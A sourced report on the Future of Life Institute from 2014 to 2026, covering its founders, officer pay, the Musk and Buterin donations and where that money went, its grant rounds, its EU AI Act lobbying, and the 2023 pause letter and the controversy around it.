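# Who has led the Future of Life Institute, 2014 to 2026

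## The five founders and the volunteer years, 2014 to 2020

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. Its *About us* page gives its mission as steering transformative technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life". By large-scale risks, FLI means catastrophes that could cripple humanity or push it towards extinction, and it focuses mainly on those from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded FLI in 2014, and they still make up its whole board, which is legally responsible for it. They ran it without pay until 2021.

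Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) uses a stricter definition: AI that can outperform humans, or learn to, on all cognitive tasks. That is very close to superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the two terms cover much the same worry in the institute's early writing.

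The best evidence on who held which post is the Form 990, the yearly return that most US charities must file with the tax authority. It lists a charity's officers, their pay, and the charity's income and spending. It shows pay from the charity separately from pay from any related organisation, meaning a separate legal body tied to the charity by common control or support. The news organisation ProPublica publishes the main figures from FLI's returns on its *Future Of Life Institute* page.

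### The founders and their posts

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was president in every year from 2014 to 2020. He was also the most publicly visible founder. He signed the annual report, and in 2018 he presented FLI's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at a large AI conference. His wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was treasurer. She was at Boston University when FLI gave out its first grants and later became a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. A married couple therefore held two of the five board seats, as president and treasurer. That probably mattered little while FLI spent two or three million dollars a year, but it matters more for the years after 2021, when the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave FLI a fortune in cryptocurrency.

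Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his fear of superhuman AI to an early investment in the London company DeepMind. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and gave money to two other research groups in the field, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He also gave to FLI, whose *Finances* page states that no donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who is a director.

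Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at DeepMind, was secretary from 2014 to 2019. She coordinated the volunteers who ran FLI at first, and was the closest the early institute had to a manager. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was an ordinary director alongside Tallinn until 2020, when he became secretary. No return from these years lists an executive director, the post Aguirre later held.

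The five founders set up FLI in March 2014 and launched it in May with a public panel at MIT, moderated by the actor Alan Alda, with Tallinn among the speakers. Up to 2020, none of them drew pay from FLI or a related organisation. The 2020 entry on ProPublica's page lists only Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre. That list looks incomplete, and Tallinn and Krakovna probably hadn't resigned, because both are listed as directors again in 2021 and FLI states that Tallinn has sat on the board since the founding.

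### Who did the daily work

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes FLI as still an all-volunteer organisation in the summer of 2015. It covers a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that the charity evaluator GiveWell had helped create. The funder's staff liked FLI's low costs but thought the volunteer model "somewhat risky". For example, FLI had no press officer for a grant programme that was bound to attract reporters. Of the six contacts FLI gave for that programme, only Jesse Galef was not on the board.

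Hiring began soon afterwards. When Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, FLI had just hired someone to write and select news for its website, and it expected a two-person communications staff to cost about $150,000 for the year. By the end of 2018 FLI had a core team of six, listed in its *2018 Annual Report* (2019): Ariel Conn, Jessica Cussins, Tucker Davey, Richard Mallah, Lucas Perry and David Stanley. Conn produced a monthly podcast, spoke for FLI at the United Nations and helped organise a meeting in Pretoria on autonomous weapons for delegates from 20 African countries. Perry started a second podcast, on how to give AI systems human values.

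Volunteers continued to work alongside them. Na Li, who joined in 2016, built a small team that translated more than 30 pages of the website into Chinese. FLI also thanked about ten other volunteers by name, including Jacob Beebe, Anna Karpunina and Kevin Wang.

FLI nonetheless reported no salaries or wages on its tax returns up to 2020. The most likely explanation is that it paid its staff as contractors, whose fees a charity reports on a different line, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

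### The Musk programme

For their first large project, the founders gathered researchers in one place and then published a text for them to sign, a pattern that much of the institute's later work followed. In January 2015 they brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. They repeated this in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, with a list of 23 principles for AI development.

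The 2015 letter brought in money almost at once. Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, pledged $10 million on 15 January and cited the signatures as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in a statement reposted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). The institute had spent only $22,410 in all of 2014. Open Philanthropy's staff were also impressed, though they doubted that the institute's ability to bring attention and credibility to a subject would achieve as much outside AI.

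FLI published its call for proposals a week after the pledge. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the first round would award about $6 million. Most grants would be for research projects of up to three years, at roughly $100,000 to $500,000 each, with larger sums for a new centre on AI policy. Work that only made AI more capable was not eligible. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education.

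Applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel assembled by FLI screened these and invited the stronger applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets. The criterion was how much good a project was expected to do per dollar, considering its scientific merit, its chance of success, the applicant's qualifications and its potential to open new lines of research. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary funders would pass over.

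On 1 July FLI announced that 37 of nearly 300 applicants would share about $7 million over three years. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists projects ranging from methods for learning human preferences to the control of autonomous weapons. The largest award by far, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy.

The field was small, and some of the grant winners had ties to FLI. Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, who both won grants, sat on its scientific advisory board. Tallinn was a donor to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. None of this shows that anyone broke the rules, and in 2015 it would have been hard to run a competition on AI safety that excluded everyone who knew the organisers. But FLI kept its reviewers' names secret, as scientific funders commonly do, so outsiders could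 not check who had stood aside from which decision. The most independent account is GiveWell's. The funder's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel had judged on quality, without unduly favouring mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups.

### Who directed it, and what Open Philanthropy added

FLI ran the programme without naming a director for it. The person most clearly identified with the work is Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, who took applicants' questions and, according to GiveWell, was "highly involved in administering" the round. The founder of Dewey's institute won the largest grant, although under FLI's rules the panel ranked the proposals. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy to run its grants on AI risk.

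There is only weak evidence that Richard Mallah, who held the title of director of AI projects at FLI, ran its grantmaking. Long Now Boston's *Richard Mallah* lists his duties as analysis, advocacy, community building and the technical direction of projects, and the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah* page describes much the same work under a later title. Neither biography mentions running a grant round, which would be a major omission if he had run one. "Technical direction of projects" might include some supervision of grantees, but Mallah was not among FLI's contacts for the 2015 awards.

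Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which is why a $6 million round paid out about $7 million. Musk had capped his contribution to the round and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million in each of three years. This was a problem because projects lasting one or two years would use money from the early instalments and leave part of the last one unspent. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer, helped redraw about ten budgets to fit the schedule, and Open Philanthropy's money covered short projects that could not be spread over three years.

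Open Philanthropy also had a say in choosing the winners. Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. In a review a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy reported that Amodei had argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff judged that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before its money arrived, and that six of the eight had since gone fairly well.

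They had complaints too. FLI had given them an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, and when they read the proposals they found significantly fewer very strong ones than it had led them to expect. The schedule was tight, and some applicants could not tell what was eligible. FLI had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have put off some strong teams. Open Philanthropy called these problems minor, and they are about what one would expect from unpaid people running their first competition in six months. (FLI staff reviewed both accounts before publication, so the criticism may be gentler than it would otherwise have been.)

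### How Musk paid

A $10 million pledge ought to stand out in a small charity's accounts. In FLI's it does not.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 |

Musk's condition explains most of this. FLI could spend only $2 million of his money a year in the first round, and its revenue ran a little above $2 million in most years. The higher figure for 2016 may include Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, since that funder completed its grant well after the round had closed. Because of the condition, FLI had to issue what it called multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan and hire.

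FLI told applicants that the grants would come from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, a public charity holds the money and makes the grants, while the donor or someone the donor trusts advises on where they should go. FLI was the adviser, so it announced its winners as "recommended" for funding. Some of Musk's money could have reached researchers this way without counting as FLI's revenue. This cannot be true of all of it, because FLI included the 2018 grants in its own spending for that year.

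The two rounds account for $8 million, $6 million in the first and $2 million in the second. The other $2 million is harder to trace. Revenue stayed above $2 million a year from 2015 to 2019 and then collapsed, which would fit a pledge paid in full in five instalments of $2 million. This inference could be wrong, because the revenue totals include other donors. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported a $4 million payment to FLI from Musk's foundation, but that is twice the missing sum, so it does not look like a final instalment.

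### The 2018 round

FLI opened its second competition in December 2017 and narrowed it to AGI. It reasoned that other funders had by then entered AI safety but mostly paid for work on nearer-term problems. The procedure hardly changed, with a short proposal, a full one by invitation, anonymous expert reviewers and the same donor-advised fund. Money was much scarcer this time, as 181 applicants asked for $47 million in all and FLI had $2 million to give. The two largest of its ten grants, at $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for a programme on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for work on controlling very general AI systems.

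FLI named no director for this round either. Krakovna came closest to speaking for it. In the July announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2018), she contrasted the round's narrow focus with the diverse topics of the first, but this does not prove that she managed it. At some point Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, mainly to organise and administer a call for technical research on AI risk, very probably this one. FLI therefore had money for an administrator, though it never publicly named one.

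No third round followed in 2019 or 2020. FLI's spending fell to $468,809 in 2020, about a sixth of the 2018 figure. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists the largest identifiable gift for that year, $176,000 in general support. At the end of 2020 FLI had $2.4 million in cash and other assets, and its officers were still unpaid.

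## The Buterin gift and who controls the money, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens. SHIB is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency with a volatile price that people buy mostly for fun or speculation. Buterin had apparently received the tokens as a gift only days earlier. FLI disclosed his donation in an EU transparency filing in 2023, but few people noticed until *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) appeared in Politico. FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, put the donation's final value at $665.8 million.

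Buterin has said he expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, and that it got about $500 million. FLI's tax returns are consistent with the $500 million figure. According to ProPublica, FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If all of that loss was on SHIB, the gift brought in about $542 million. FLI lost another $90.0 million on sales in 2022, and if that was also on SHIB, the gift brought in about $452 million.

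### Where the money went in 2022

FLI's net assets fell by more than half a billion dollars in a single year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets, end of 2021 | $537,063,467 |
| Revenue in 2022 | −$85,626,657 |
| Expenses in 2022 | −$379,048,482 |
| Other changes | −$60,810,824 |
| Net assets, end of 2022 | $11,577,504 |

FLI's revenue was negative because charities subtract losses on asset sales when they report revenue. The $90.0 million loss far exceeded FLI's $4.4 million of investment income and $21,898 in donations.

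The "other changes" were also investment losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show total investment losses of $150.8 million for 2022, realised and unrealised. FLI lost $90.0 million of that on sales, and the remaining $60.8 million is presumably the fall in value of investments it had not sold. Over 2021 and 2022 together, FLI lost about $274 million on investments, or two-fifths of the gift's value on paper.

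FLI gave away most of the remaining money as grants, which totaled $372.7 million in 2022. About half of that went to two new charities run by FLI's directors.

The larger of the two is the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaking body in Sparks, Nevada. The grants database Kindora lists a $162.6 million payment from FLI to establish it. Its first tax return, republished by the charity-data website Siviq, names four directors: Tegmark as president, Aguirre as secretary, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Tallinn. It had no employees. At the end of 2022 it held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities.

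FLI also gave $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which develops and supports new institutions. Bordelon reported that the foundation planned to start three to five organisations a year. It spent nothing in 2022. Its return, also on Siviq, lists the same four directors.

Krakovna was on neither board, which left the Tegmarks with two of the four votes at each new charity, so Aguirre and Tallinn could not have outvoted them. The charities also reported different numbers of independent directors among the same four people. Independence depends largely on whether directors take pay from the charity or a related organisation. The Lightcone Foundation reported one independent director, presumably Tallinn. The Future of Life Foundation reported all four as independent, which looks like a mistake, since FLI was paying three of them.

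That leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants. FLI's ordinary grantmaking was far too small to account for it. The *2022 Annual Report* (2023) highlights five FLI grants, which total $3.7 million. Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. The fund is therefore the most likely destination for most of the $185 million, though no published figure confirms it. FLI had used a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for the Musk grants, and the Lightcone Foundation put $10 million into one there in 2022. Outsiders can learn little about money held this way, because the host charity does not normally publish each fund's balance.

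Cumming called the arrangement routine for nonprofits with large resources. It may well be, but FLI explained it poorly. In its annual report, FLI put its 2022 spending on "FLI activities" at $4.4 million and mentioned neither of the new foundations.

### How the money comes back

FLI now formally ranks below the Future of Life Foundation. In its 2024 tax return, which Siviq also republishes, FLI describes itself as a supporting organisation of the foundation, meaning a charity that is exempt from the rules for private foundations because of its ties to a public charity. The Lightcone Foundation has the same status. This status probably matters a lot to FLI, because a charity funded by one donor would usually count as a private foundation, and US law heavily taxes lobbying by private foundations. FLI's formal rank has little practical effect while the same people run all three organisations.

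The Lightcone Foundation has been sending growing amounts of money back to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page lists payments of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, which match the donated investments recorded for 2023 and 2024 in FLI's *Audited Financial Statements*. In 2025 the figure was $45.2 million, about 99% of FLI's revenue, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year.

FLI had only $5.7 million in assets at the end of 2025, so the people who control the Lightcone Foundation largely decide how much FLI can spend. In 2023 and 2024 the foundation also gave about $8 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation. At the 2025 rate, FLI alone would take a little over three years to use up what the foundation held at the end of 2022, although investment gains and the donor-advised money should make the money last longer.

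### Aguirre, Tegmark and their pay

Aguirre was the first founder FLI paid, receiving $62,118 in 2021 while he was board secretary. He first appears as executive director on the return for 2022. In their introduction to that year's annual report, he and Tegmark described "a major organizational restructuring", and he probably took the post as part of it. No return up to 2024 lists anyone else in the post, so he seems to be the only person who has held it.

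Tegmark was still listed as president on the return for 2024. Aguirre had the title of president and CEO by March 2026, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page listed him with that title and Tegmark as founder and chair. Since Aguirre took over the title of president from Tegmark, the two changes probably happened together, sometime after the end of 2024. However, the page still has Aguirre under the heading "Executive Director", his old title, which also appears in the accounts that FLI's auditors signed in June 2026.

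The change in who did the work seems to have come before the new titles. On 30 October 2022 Aguirre replaced Tegmark as president of the Future of Life Foundation. In 2024 FLI reported that Aguirre worked 38 hours a week for it and Tegmark 16, although it still named Tegmark as its principal officer.

Chita-Tegmark moved from treasurer to secretary in 2023, and Aguirre became treasurer as well as executive director. The 2024 return lists both of them as board secretary, which is probably a clerical error.

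| Year | Aguirre | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $62,118 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 | $391,144 | $466,421 | $91,827 |
| 2023 | $466,686 | $409,755, from a related organisation | $27,077 |
| 2024 | $474,839 | $457,840, from a related organisation | $0 |

These figures exclude benefits, which were worth $38,783 to Aguirre in 2024. Tallinn and Krakovna took no pay in any of these years. The 2022 amounts also appear on the Lightcone Foundation's return, but only as pay from FLI, so they are not second salaries.

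After 2022 FLI no longer paid Tegmark, its president, directly. A related organisation paid him, so FLI's own payroll for 2023 and 2024 does not show his pay. ProPublica's summary of the returns does not name that organisation.

FLI reported that a subcommittee of independent directors set executive pay in 2024. The subcommittee considered pay for similar jobs at nonprofits of similar size and the person's previous earnings. This is a normal safeguard, but a weak one here, because FLI counted only two of its five directors as independent. They were presumably Tallinn and Krakovna, the only two who were neither paid by FLI or a related organisation nor married to someone who was. In 2025 FLI paid one director, almost certainly Aguirre, $470,826 through its payroll. It also paid $333,185 in consulting fees to a director it did not name.

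### Who gives out the grants

FLI has no director of grants. The closest role is grants manager, which Andrea Berman has held since at least 2022. In 2026 FLI lists her on its operations and grants team with Ben Eisenpress, the director of operations, and Ines Lee, an impact evaluator. Berman earned $128,169 in 2023, which put her among FLI's best-paid staff, but a grants manager usually runs the process and does not decide who gets the grants.

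It is unclear who does make them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its finances page that the board keeps its policy positions in line with its mission, but it does not describe a similar role for the board in grants. It also does not say in its annual report whether outside experts still review proposals, as they did in the Musk rounds. Staff probably do much of the reviewing, since 28% of the $4.4 million FLI spent on its own activities in 2022 went on personnel for grant review, research, management and similar work.

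FLI's best-known grants since 2021 are named after Buterin. In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme funded by his gift, and in 2022 it named the first Vitalik Buterin Fellows in AI Existential Safety. They were eight PhD students, including Stephen Casper and Zhijing Jin, and one postdoctoral researcher, Nisan Stiennon. FLI promised them tuition, a stipend and a research fund for the length of their studies, and it arranges for them to meet other researchers in the field.

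The rest of the money has gone to a wide mix of causes. The largest grant FLI highlighted for 2022 was $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, which stores and sequences the DNA of threatened species. Others included $1 million each for the Foresight Institute, which promotes beneficial technology, and for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded. FLI also invited proposals for research on the effects of nuclear war, such as urban fires and failing food supplies.

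In 2024 the largest sum, $2.5 million, went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to several projects, including the AI policy group Encode and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.5 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study how AI affects global risks.

Some of these grants raise the same worry as the 2015 round, when FLI funded people with ties to it. Wise Ancestors received another $169,000 in 2024, and by the time of the 2025 audit Aguirre sat on the Wise Ancestors board. FLI reported that all directors and officers had filed disclosure statements for 2024, that the whole board had reviewed them, and that it had found no conflicts of interest. Aguirre may have joined the Wise Ancestors board after the grant, and funders often sit on the boards of charities they support.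 Still, the finding of no conflicts would be easier to trust if FLI said who approved the grants.

FLI granted other charities $9.2 million in 2023, $7.3 million in 2024 and $26.7 million in 2025, the last out of total spending of $46.2 million. The small grants team now handles several times as much money as the volunteers did in the Musk years, even without counting grants that the donor-advised fund pays directly.

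### The Nya Dagbladet affair

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. FLI never paid the money, but this was its most damaging grant. Expo's headline called the recipient a "pro-nazi group" and described FLI as a nonprofit funded by Elon Musk. That description of FLI was out of date, because Buterin had by then given far more than Musk.

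Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only during due diligence, its background check on the recipient, a few months after making the offer, and had then immediately revoked the grant. If so, the check worked but came far too late. FLI had offered the newspaper's foundation a six-figure sum before learning what the newspaper stood for, which ought to have taken only a few hours of reading. The affair suggests that FLI's grantmaking process had not developed as quickly as its funds had grown. Its staff had grown from what Tegmark and Aguirre called a "bare handful" in 2021 to about 20 in the 2022 report.

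### What donors can and cannot do

FLI accepts no money from governments, from Big Tech or from companies trying to build AGI. It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, so Musk's AI company could not fund it today, although he paid for its first grants. The published rule covers companies but does not mention gifts from their shareholders.

FLI can be choosy because it hardly needs new donors. It did only limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the rest of its spending from what it calls "funds functioning as an endowment". Its accounts show most of that money as the contribution from the Lightcone Foundation.

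In March 2026 Buterin, whose gift had made FLI rich, publicly criticised its turn towards political advocacy. He has no formal power to reverse it. FLI describes the gift as unconditional and says he "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making".

FLI's accounts support Buterin's description of the trend. Its lobbying costs rose from $89,004 in 2021 to $401,201 in 2024, well below its legal limit of $1 million a year. Spending on marketing and communications grew much faster, from $1.0 million in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025. Grants remain the largest item by far, but they are not all for research. In 2024, for example, FLI gave $25,000 to Future Coalition for "advocacy for a future with human-centered artificial intelligence".

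## The policy team and the pause letter, 2021 to 2024

FLI's policy team began with one employee, Jared Brown, the director of US and international policy. He earned $124,136 in 2021, nearly all of the $129,158 that FLI paid in wages to non-officers. ProPublica's summaries of FLI's tax returns list Mark Brakel as director of policy from 2022 and Landon Klein as director of US policy from 2023.

| Year | Brown | Brakel | Klein |
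|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124,136 | – | – |
| 2022 | $115,085 | $138,654 | – |
| 2023 | – | $153,003 | $132,021 |
| 2024 | – | $182,853 | $186,436 |

Brown had probably left by 2023. The starting dates are less certain. A return names only officers and the best-paid staff, so Brakel and Klein may each have joined before they first appear in one.

By mid-2026 Brakel was global director of policy. In Washington, Michael Kleinman headed US policy, Klein's former area, and Jason Van Beek was chief government affairs officer. Risto Uuk headed European policy and research. The Future of Life Institute listed 20 of its 38 staff under policy, including specialists for the United Nations, the UK, Korea and the Middle East.

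Before joining the institute, Brakel was a policy adviser to the Dutch government and a diplomat in Iraq, according to SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), a short biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then earned a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins school of international studies. His team advises governments on how to handle increasingly advanced AI.

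### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The team's one legislative success that people outside FLI also recognise, at least in part, is the EU AI Act's coverage of general-purpose models. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or sort CVs. FLI wanted the law to cover such models. Otherwise, most of the duties would fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, often a small firm that could neither inspect nor fix it.

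The large technology companies' lobbying went well at first. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. The group had earlier reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that both the Council and the Parliament had postponed dealing with general-purpose systems after a "lobby blitz" by industry.

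The final Act, which the Parliament passed in March 2024, has separate rules for these models. Every developer must document its model, give information to the firms that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

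The best outside evidence of FLI's part in this is a Politico report, which the Armenian news site NEWS.am summarised. Politico credited FLI with influencing some of the most controversial elements of the Act over the previous year, and described Google and Microsoft as having lost arguments to FLI. Most people agreed that FLI had been effective in Brussels, though some feared that it drew attention from pressing threats to unlikely ones.

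Both this account and Corporate Europe Observatory's can be right, although they seem to conflict. FLI's side got general-purpose AI into the negotiations, and the companies then got the difficult decisions postponed. The main change afterwards was ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which made it very hard to pass an AI law that ignored such systems. FLI therefore deserves some credit for the Act covering general-purpose AI, but less for how strict the final rules are.

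### The letter and its signatures

FLI's most famous publication, the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

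FLI quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and answered, "That point is now." It wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts and have outsiders audit them, but it did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. From governments it wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. FLI published a longer policy paper on 12 April.

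FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Musk was one of them, and many people suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark called that idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

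It is less clear who decided to publish the letter. Tegmark, then FLI's president, is the most likely person. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, writes that Tegmark helped lead the effort and quotes him describing the letter's purpose as "my key goal". It is unknown whether the board voted on it.

More than 1,800 people had signed the letter by 31 March and more than 30,000 by September. FLI's page has since shown 31,810 signatures, although a February 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* page shows 33,705. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts the number above 50,000 within two months, a figure that may include names FLI had not yet checked.

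FLI had trouble verifying signatures at first. The names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list, which also included the rapper Ja Rule. *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, in Pirate Wires, reports that Aguirre confirmed the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and said FLI had removed them. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that other false names included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter.

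FLI said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that pranksters had added names before FLI was ready to verify them. It tightened its checks and said that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, an assurance that didn't cover the rest. The mistake was embarrassing for a group asking other people to be careful, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the prominent signatures, because FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication.

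### What the signatories believed

The 2023 signatures are harder to interpret than the ones that impressed Musk in 2015, because many people signed the pause letter although they only partly agreed with it.

The best evidence for this is a study that two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, wrote for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part, 21 in interviews and the rest by filling in short forms. The interviewees included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives from five continents.

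Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

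Their fears also varied widely. James Koppel, a programming researcher, worried about extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build systems beyond GPT-4. Most of the others did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), worried about propagandists using AI to manipulate politics. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said it was "bad engineering" for companies to release products they did not understand. All of them believed that the companies were moving too fast.

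The sample can't be used to estimate percentages for all the signatories. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, MIT was heavily over-represented, and people willing to discuss their doubts may have been the most likely to answer. But the study shows that signing was weak evidence that someone believed in extinction risk, even among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

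### The charge of neglecting present harms

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, were among the letter's angriest critics. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege". Gebru and others thought it played up a science-fiction future and neglected the problems AI was already causing.

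Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing someone meant only that they endorsed "that sentence", not the whole letter. The second point is weak because the sentence is about the dangers of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", while the critics' work was about systems without it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher in the footnote, made this complaint. Her paper had argued that present-day AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war and climate change, and AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so.

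Tegmark's first point is stronger. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and in its FAQ FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among the harms that concerned it. FLI also cited its support for the EU AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Still, the letter never mentions discrimination or bias, which were central to the critics' work. FLI seems to have accepted some of this criticism. In October 2023, according to its *FLI Open Letters* page, it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, now called Encode, calling for three US policies to deal with "both present harms and emerging threats".

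### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

Fortune (2023) raised the practical objection that the letter asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone could tell whether a lab had stopped. Mitchell added that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI answered her point in the FAQ, where it proposed measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold. That was a reasonable answer, and the EU later used the same kind of measure in the AI Act.

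Verification was harder. Tegmark told Albergotti that access to the huge chip clusters companies use to train their largest models was the easiest thing to regulate, because few firms make the chips and the clusters use so much power that "you can detect it from space". Governments could require chip makers to know who their big customers were, much as they restrict access to enriched uranium. He also argued that China's leaders fear losing control to a company's superintelligence and so have their own reasons to restrain Chinese firms.

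These arguments support regulation over several years, but they don't show how anyone could have checked compliance with a voluntary halt in the spring of 2023, when no such system existed. Tegmark also weakened his case by predicting that people would eventually build equally powerful AI with far less hardware. If he is right, monitoring the big clusters would only delay the problem.

FLI's better argument was that the labs would themselves like a pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove the pressure. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, agreed about the pressure but thought a pause unlikely because the companies did not trust each other to stop. Aguirre blamed the companies, complaining in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that they would not say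 how a slowdown might happen.

### What followed

No company announced a pause. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time", but he was describing the company's existing plans. He thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. A year after the letter came out, Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

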